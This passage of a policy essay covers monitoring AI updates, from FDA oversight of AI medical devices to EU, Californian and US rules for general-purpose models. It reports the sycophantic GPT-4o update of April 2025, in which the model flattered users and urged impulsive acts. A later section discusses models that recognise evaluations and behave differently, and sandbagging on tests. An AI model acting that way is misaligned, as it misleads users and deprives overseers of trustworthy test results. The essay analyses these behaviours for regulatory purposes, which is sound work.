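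Before installing the program, a hospital should decide who may switch it off. Otherwise, if the monitoring chart triggers an alarm, the vendor, the radiologists and the IT department may each wait for another to act.

### What public reports and recalls catch

The FDA's own warning system is a public database of adverse events. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, as well as malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they recurred. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while individual doctors can choose whether to report.

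In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined this database and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for a set of 823 AI devices. A handful of devices accounted for nearly all the reports, and most had none. The lack of reports doesn't establish that those devices were safe, because the system isn't designed to detect drift. Its categories are death, injury and malfunction, which don't fit a model that has become slightly less accurate for a new group of patients.

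For example, when the brain-scan program's sensitivity falls to 0.85, it misses 15 bleeds in every 100 instead of 10. Nobody can tell the five extra misses from the ten that the FDA accepted when it cleared the device, so doctors have no particular reason to report any of them. This kind of decline can only be detected by dividing misses by total bleeds, and the database doesn't record the total.

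Recalls give a somewhat better picture. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Dai and colleagues found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to have been recalled. This doesn't prove that more validation would have prevented the recalls, because the devices also differed in many other ways, but the number of early recalls suggests that some faults could have been found before sale. A low number of later recalls is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that devices kept working or that nobody checked.

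The FDA has acknowledged that it needs better methods. Malek reports in *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that on 30 September 2025 the agency asked the public to share practical experience of measuring how AI devices, including those built on generative AI, perform in use. The request, which was open for comment until 1 December 2025, did not require anyone to monitor devices.

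### The FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI

The FDA put much more emphasis on monitoring in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026. A program that detects bleeds takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer, while a device built on a language model may accept any question. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the behaviour of such a device can also change without retraining, when someone edits its standing instructions, its reference documents or its safety filters.

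Few such devices have reached the regulated market. The health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that was generative. That appears to leave out UpDoc's software, which was cleared in December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, describes the software in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, which may explain the omission.

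#### Two axes of risk

The paper suggests judging each function by what it does and by how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels for the first criterion. A function can give information without directing anyone, as a heart-risk score does; direct an action, for example by urging a patient to seek emergency care; act under a clinician's supervision; or act alone.

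The risk of a system can depend more on the consequences of its output than on how independently it acts. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice on adjusting insulin ranks as high risk even though it is only information. The FDA also considers whether a conversation that begins with general facts may end with instructions to the patient, and it doubts that adding "talk to your doctor" makes such an output less directive.

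The grid is a sensible way to think about risk, but developers can't yet tell from it what they need to do. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper doesn't connect the grid to the three existing device classes or specify how much testing each part of the grid would require. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asks for objective criteria and worked examples in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of the risk.

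The Chamber objects to treating functions as riskier merely because patients use them. The objection is fair for an app that prepares questions for the next appointment. But the FDA's worry seems well founded for advice that a patient acts on right away, because most patients can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

#### An exam and a period of supervised practice

Nobody can test every conversation a device might have, so the FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment modelled on how doctors qualify, with a set of benchmarks in place of the exam. Innolitics lists ten elements, including recognising emergencies, staying within the device's intended scope, expressing uncertainty and performing consistently when a user rephrases a question. Sending everyone to hospital or sending too few people would count as a failure.

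Clinical confirmation would follow. In its lightest form, the developer would run the device on past patients' data. In a "shadow deployment", the device would work on live cases without showing its answers to the people giving care. Some devices might need a prospective trial. The FDA would test "the final user-facing device, as configured", not the general-purpose model inside it.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that benchmarking and confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and wonders whether new names will help. Lenz also notes that the paper never explains how a developer should write down what an open-ended device is meant to do, which must be done before setting any pass mark. The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it implies general, human-like ability, and would prefer tests of specific tasks.

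The comparison with doctors is also weak because a device may be running a different model within a month of approval, while a doctor is still the same person after passing the exam.

#### When another company changes the model

Many of these devices will depend on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trains and updates. The device maker may not know how that company trained the model or when it will change. The FDA's idea is a voluntary master file, in which the model's developer would give the agency confidential information about its training data, known failures and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications. Having a file wouldn't mean the model was approved for any medical use, and device makers would still have to prove that their own products were safe.

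A voluntary file is useful only if model developers submit one. According to Innolitics, the FDA recognises in its paper that they have "limited incentive to disclose". A large developer earns little from medical devices compared with its other business, and might prefer not to disclose its failures.

Device makers can protect themselves in the meantime by insisting on a fixed version of the model and advance notice of changes. Innolitics proposes rerunning a standard test every night to catch unannounced changes. This would detect a new model quickly, provided the test allowed for ordinary variation in the model's answers. It wouldn't reveal a change in the patients, because the test questions stay the same.

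The paper proposes using the original benchmark scores as a baseline and repeating the tests after a change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of possible controls, from a note in the manufacturer's own files to FDA authorisation before the change. Change control plans fall between these, but Hall Render sees a tension in using them, because a device maker can hardly list in advance the changes another company will make to the underlying model.

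#### Less proof before sale in return for closer monitoring

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely once it is on the market. Monitoring might combine repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' reviews of a sample of real conversations, and checks for drift.

The Innolitics article, whose author has campaigned for this since 2024, correctly argues that a study before sale covers one version of the software and one group of patients, while monitoring continues. It also says that collecting the evidence after launch instead saves companies time and money, which gives the industry a strong interest in that change.

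The brain-scan program gives a rough idea of how many more bleeds would be missed if hospitals monitored it separately instead of pooling their results. Suppose a new version is believed to find 90% of bleeds but finds only 85%, and it reaches 400 small hospitals that together see 10,000 bleeds a month. If each hospital keeps its own chart with a 55-point line, it will see an average of 200 bleeds before its alarm goes off. Across all the hospitals, that is 80,000 bleeds and 4,000 extra misses. A single pooled chart, with its line raised to keep false alarms eight years apart, would need only about 680 bleeds, or two days' worth, and would allow about 34 extra misses.

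But the chart can't start until the diagnoses arrive, and each month of delay would add another 500 missed bleeds. The non-inferiority test on 1,764 bleeds would almost certainly have stopped this version before any patient relied on it.

The exchange looks reasonable when outcomes are common, known quickly and recorded in one shared place, and when the FDA or the manufacturer can stop the device at once. It looks much worse for rare and serious failures. If one conversation in a thousand contains dangerous advice, a clinician who reviews 200 at random each month has only an 18% chance of seeing any. A 95% chance would require about 3,000 reviews. The FDA asks whether other AI systems could do some of this work, and recognises that someone would have to evaluate them first. A supervising system built on the same foundation model as the device might make the same mistakes.

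Lenz doubts that the FDA will do this. Its earlier guidance already allowed data gathered after sale to fill gaps in the evidence for some devices, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data. A new pilot called TEMPO may show whether that has changed. MedTech Dive reports that companies in the pilot can collect data from real use while exempt from authorisation before sale. One of them, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice.

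### Who should do the monitoring?

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they gave the agency widely differing advice. One of the sharpest disagreements is over who should be responsible for the tools' safety and performance. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want the FDA to hold developers responsible, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but "that's not always happening". Owens thinks hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

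CTA, the technology industry's trade group, has also told the FDA that few established protocols cover who should monitor these tools, or how. It wants guidance specific to generative AI, but warns against burdensome mandates and prefers partnerships between the agency, developers and hospitals.

The providers have the better argument about who should be accountable. A small hospital can't evaluate a language model, and it would need months to notice even a simple fall in sensitivity. But the developer needs the hospital's diagnoses to calculate sensitivity. A workable rule would make the developer responsible for analyzing the pooled data and acting on the results, and require each hospital that uses the device to report outcomes in a standard form. Large hospitals could do more of their own checking. Somebody would have to pay the small ones for the record-keeping, or the data would come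 mostly from the hospitals with the most staff and perhaps the best results.

Whether the FDA could impose such a rule is uncertain. Its paper deliberately leaves open whether the ideas fit within its present powers. Lenz thinks the suggestions for design and testing before sale fit existing processes, but the controls after sale may need new authority. Under the quality rules, a design change triggers new verification, but a device's performance can drift without a design change. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports a separate doubt about whether the agency has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. American states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices, so an assessment modelled on medical licensing could blur that division.

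The industry hasn't always thought new powers were necessary. After an FDA advisory committee met on generative AI in November 2024, the device makers' lobby AdvaMed argued that the agency already had enough tools before and after sale, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). Existing powers might be enough to make monitoring a condition of authorising a particular device. But the exchange in the discussion paper also depends on removing a device quickly when monitoring shows poor results, and the FDA can order a recall only if there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. If Congress legislates, it should let the agency set a performance floor at authorisation and suspend the device when results fall below it.

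The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and no draft guidance appears to have followed by early December. The health department says the responses will inform future guidance. Covington warns that this guidance could take months or years, since the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to an action plan in 2021 and to the main guidance only later. But the first change control plans appeared as early as 2020, before either the statute or the guidance. The FDA may likewise decide how much monitoring is enough for individual devices before it issues general guidance.

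## Applying these methods to general-purpose AI models

A hospital can monitor its brain-scan program because the program has an agreed purpose. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, has no single intended use. The same version may help one person with a tax return and another with a divorce. Its developer may also replace it every few months. Edited instructions can change the model's behaviour without retraining, as they can in medical devices built on language models. New tools or a memory of earlier conversations can do the same.

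### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

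OpenAI builds an update by testing many small changes separately and combining them into one model. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked good on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

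The company ran several kinds of test before the release:

| Test | What it measured | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
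| Hands-on checks by staff | How the model felt to use | Some testers found it slightly off |

None of these tests was designed to measure sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Managers gave more weight to the good test results than to a few testers' unease.

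A larger trial would not have helped, because OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to get good ratings. With ten times as many users, OpenAI would only have measured more precisely how much people like a model that agrees with them.

Monitoring worked much better. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It edited the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

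OpenAI then promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks, planned an early trial for volunteers in some cases, and said it would announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI chose them and decides whether it has kept to them.

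### When a modification counts in Europe

The EU's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models that are separate from its rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment software. A company that modifies someone else's model may take on the duties of a provider. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's capabilities, generality, or systemic risk, which roughly means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

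Under the Commission's indicative threshold, a modification is significant if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, another company could use up to 10²⁵ to modify it without becoming a provider. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. A company that exceeds the threshold has duties only for its modification.

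By contrast, any further training by the original developer is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. OpenAI could therefore have retrained GPT-4o as much as it liked without crossing the one-third threshold.

A computing threshold is a reasonable way to decide who has to file documents, because it is easy to check and keeps small firms out of the rules, which is what the Commission wanted. Its *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning will fall below the line. But the threshold is a poor way to decide which changes need testing, because the amount of computation is a poor guide to the harm. The April update went wrong because of what OpenAI rewarded in training, and a company could weaken a model's refusal to help with weapons using far less than a third of the original computation.

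#### Updating the safety report

The Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the Act, uses a broader trigger. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that signs up gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined. The chapter's examples include further training, access to new tools, more computation at the time of use, a serious incident, and new evidence that the original tests were unreliable.

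If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it has to reassess the risks and finish the update before release. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. The Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for older models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

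This is a better trigger than computation because it covers tools and new uses as well as training. But it probably wouldn't have stopped the GPT-4o update. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons such as chemical and biological ones, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Flattery doesn't fit neatly into any of these, although developers are also supposed to consider public mental health under the Code. Another problem is that developers can apply the trigger only to effects they already suspect. OpenAI expected a subtle change, so it might well have concluded that nothing material had happened.

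#### Lighter treatment for similar models

A developer can skip some of the work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause large-scale harm, and must know of no difference that could materially increase the risk. The new model's benchmark scores for general ability and dangerous skills must also be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer doesn't need the six-monthly updates either.

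This resembles a non-inferiority test in reverse, since the developer has to show that the new version is no *better* at dangerous tasks. The reference model must have been through a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication. Requiring a full assessment helps prevent small increases in risk from adding up, but the exception for older models is generous, because it doesn't require them to have been assessed to the Code's standard.

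The scores measure ability, so they may not change when a model becomes more sycophantic. The ban on known differences might not help either, because a fault that nobody has tested for isn't a known difference.

### California's SB 53

California's law on the most advanced models, *SB 53* (2025), has applied since January 2026. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow their own framework for managing catastrophic risks.

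The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that a developer must review the framework every year. A developer that makes a "material modification" has 30 days to publish the modified framework with a justification, but the law doesn't define "material modification". How often a retrained model needs a report will likewise depend on how developers interpret "substantially modified".

Under California's SB 53, a large developer has to comply with its own framework, much as a device manufacturer has to follow its change control plan once the FDA has reviewed and authorised it. However, no Californian official has to approve the framework, and according to the law firm ZwillGen, the law leaves out the yearly third-party audits in an earlier bill, SB 1047. SB 53 therefore requires developers to plan but provides no reliable way to tell good plans from bad ones, though publication at least lets outsiders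 compare the plan with what the developer does.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has mostly asked AI companies for promises. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, and that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the accord. It has four layers (internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight), and the signatories treat it as "morally binding", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Basu (2026) was more critical, writing in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that companies were to police themselves.

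The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. The controls are meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date.

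Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are still voluntary and that no date is set for the auditors to finish. The deadline for hiring auditors is also a month before the standards are due, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what it will audit against. The audits could still be useful if the auditors help make the standards specific enough that a company could fail them. If each company writes its own standards and pays its own auditor, the audits may show only that it has the paperwork.

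The government reviews frontier models under a separate voluntary framework, which is harder to judge because the administration had not published it by September. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the President to release it. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether an updated model needs a new review.

The European, Californian and federal arrangements rely mainly on management, with few required results:

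| Arrangement | What it requires | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| EU one-third test | New duties for a modifier above a set amount of computation | Closest to prescriptive, because it fixes a number for an input |
| EU Model Report updates | A new risk assessment when the old justification no longer holds | Management-based |
| EU "similarly safe or safer" test | Benchmark scores no higher than a reference model's | Partly performance-based |
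| SB 53 transparency report | Publication by the time a new or substantially modified model is deployed | Prescriptive |
| SB 53 framework | A risk plan that the developer writes and follows | Management-based |
| White House Accord | Safety teams, audits, controls and board review | Management-based and voluntary |

### Models that recognise a test

Regulators might want to require results in place of some of this planning, but general-purpose models create a new problem for performance tests. A language model can learn to recognise a test without anybody intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise an emissions test. The model can learn this because test questions often look different from real requests.

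There is now good evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from both tests and real use and asked which were which. The best model scored an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large international group of experts, found that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use.

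A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily behave differently in one, but a regulator can't assume that it behaves the same. Suppose a model gives dangerous help on 5% of harmful requests in ordinary use but only 1% when it detects a test, and it detects 80% of tests. Its measured rate will be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%, so it would pass a limit of 2%. A test with 100,000 requests would measure the 1.8% almost exactly, but the rate in ordinary use would still be 5%. The sample sizes calculated for the brain-scan program all assume that it doesn't detect when it is in a trial.

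A model could also do badly on tests on purpose, which developers call sandbagging. This would be a particular problem under the EU's test for similar models, where a low score on dangerous skills leads to lighter treatment. The Code lists a model's ability to recognise evaluations as a possible source of risk and requires evaluators to use methods that reduce deception during tests.

Performance tests are still worth running because a failure reveals a real problem, but a pass is weaker evidence because the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. Regulators could ask developers to report how often a model seems to recognise each test, and to build some tests from real conversations with personal details removed. Regulators should also compare test results with samples from ordinary use, as they would to check whether a car manufacturer had cheated on a test.

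### A list of permitted updates

A developer could write a version of the FDA's change control plan for a general-purpose model. One entry might let the developer adjust the model's tone using people's ratings, as long as the new version corrects users' mistakes at least as often as the old one did. GPT-4o's April update might have failed that test before anyone outside OpenAI used it.

The EU's Code already has a similar but much looser requirement. A Model Report must describe, at a high level, how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ, but it doesn't have to set a pass mark for each change.

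The best objection is that a list of changes doesn't limit their effects. The FDA can authorise a plan because the device keeps its intended use, so a reviewer knows which results matter. The nearest equivalent for a general-purpose model is a specification of how it should behave, which the Code requires. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* suggests checking a specification for omissions by comparing it with the company's advertising and tests. That would be useful, but OpenAI's specification mentioned sycophancy and the company still had no release test for it. The trouble with the April update also seems to have come from the combination of changes, each of which would have looked reasonable on a list.

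Settings outside the model make the list even harder to test. A model with eight tools and a memory, each of which users can switch on or off, has 512 configurations before anyone edits its instructions. OpenAI's emergency fix on the Sunday night changed the instructions, so a strict list would have needed an exception for it.

A list would therefore work best for narrow changes whose effects are easy to contain, such as adding a tool that can read files but not alter them. After each retraining, developers should have to run the same set of tests on the combined model, whatever they meant to change.

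### A safety case for each release

A safety case seems better suited to a product with many uses, because the developer can argue about each kind of harm separately. The EU's Model Report is already close to a safety case. It must include a detailed justification for accepting the risks and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Those conditions are the most useful part for handling updates. If a developer writes that its argument holds only while the model can't run programs on its own, it needs a new argument when it adds a tool that lets the model do so.

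The strongest objection is that testing takes time. The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 working days for most risks and methods. A month has about 21, so a developer that releases a version every month would finish testing one just as it had to start on the next. Retraining also affects nearly every claim in the argument at once, as it does for self-driving systems that use a single model for everything.

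One compromise is to require a full case for major models and a short supplement for small updates, but the developer has to decide which updates are small. After April 2025, OpenAI concluded that no launch is "small". A regulator could reduce the risk of significant updates being treated as small by requiring the supplement to include tests of behaviour as well as ability, and by having an outside evaluator fully assess a few small updates chosen at random. Developers would then have a reason to classify their updates honestly.

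### Measuring outcomes continuously

Monitoring revealed the GPT-4o problem within two days, which makes continuous measurement attractive. An electric grid company can retrain its software freely because regulators measure grid frequency continuously. A chatbot developer can also see much of what its product does, and can often replace a bad version within a day.

But a general-purpose model has no equivalent of frequency. User satisfaction is the easiest thing to measure, and in April 2025 it was misleading. Someone who leaves a good job because a chatbot praised a foolish plan may give the response a thumbs-up and never report what happened next.

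Rare harms are as hard to find by sampling in general-purpose models as in medical devices built on language models, and they may affect far more people. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, and one in 10,000 of those conversations encouraged a dangerous delusion, there would be 50,000 a week, and reviewers would never see most of them. People also have good reason to object to anyone reading their conversations.

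Under the Code, developers should gather users' feedback, provide ways to report problems and study patterns of use while protecting privacy. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, including two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. These duties are worthwhile, but they depend on someone connecting the harm to the model.

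A regulator could still set limits on a few behaviours that happen often enough to be counted. To test for sycophancy, the developer could give each version of the model the same flawed plan many times, varying whether the user loves or doubts it, and measure how much the model's assessment changes. People other than the user could also rate a sample of real conversations for sycophancy, with consent. These checks would catch another update like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025, but they wouldn't reveal whether a model could help someone make a weapon, which has to be tested before release.

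Continuous measures also depend on the developer being able to see the model in use and withdraw it. OpenAI could do both because GPT-4o ran on servers it controlled. If a developer publishes a model's weights for download, other people can run and modify copies that the developer can't observe, and they can refuse any update it issues. Nearly all of the protection for those models has to come from the tests before publication.
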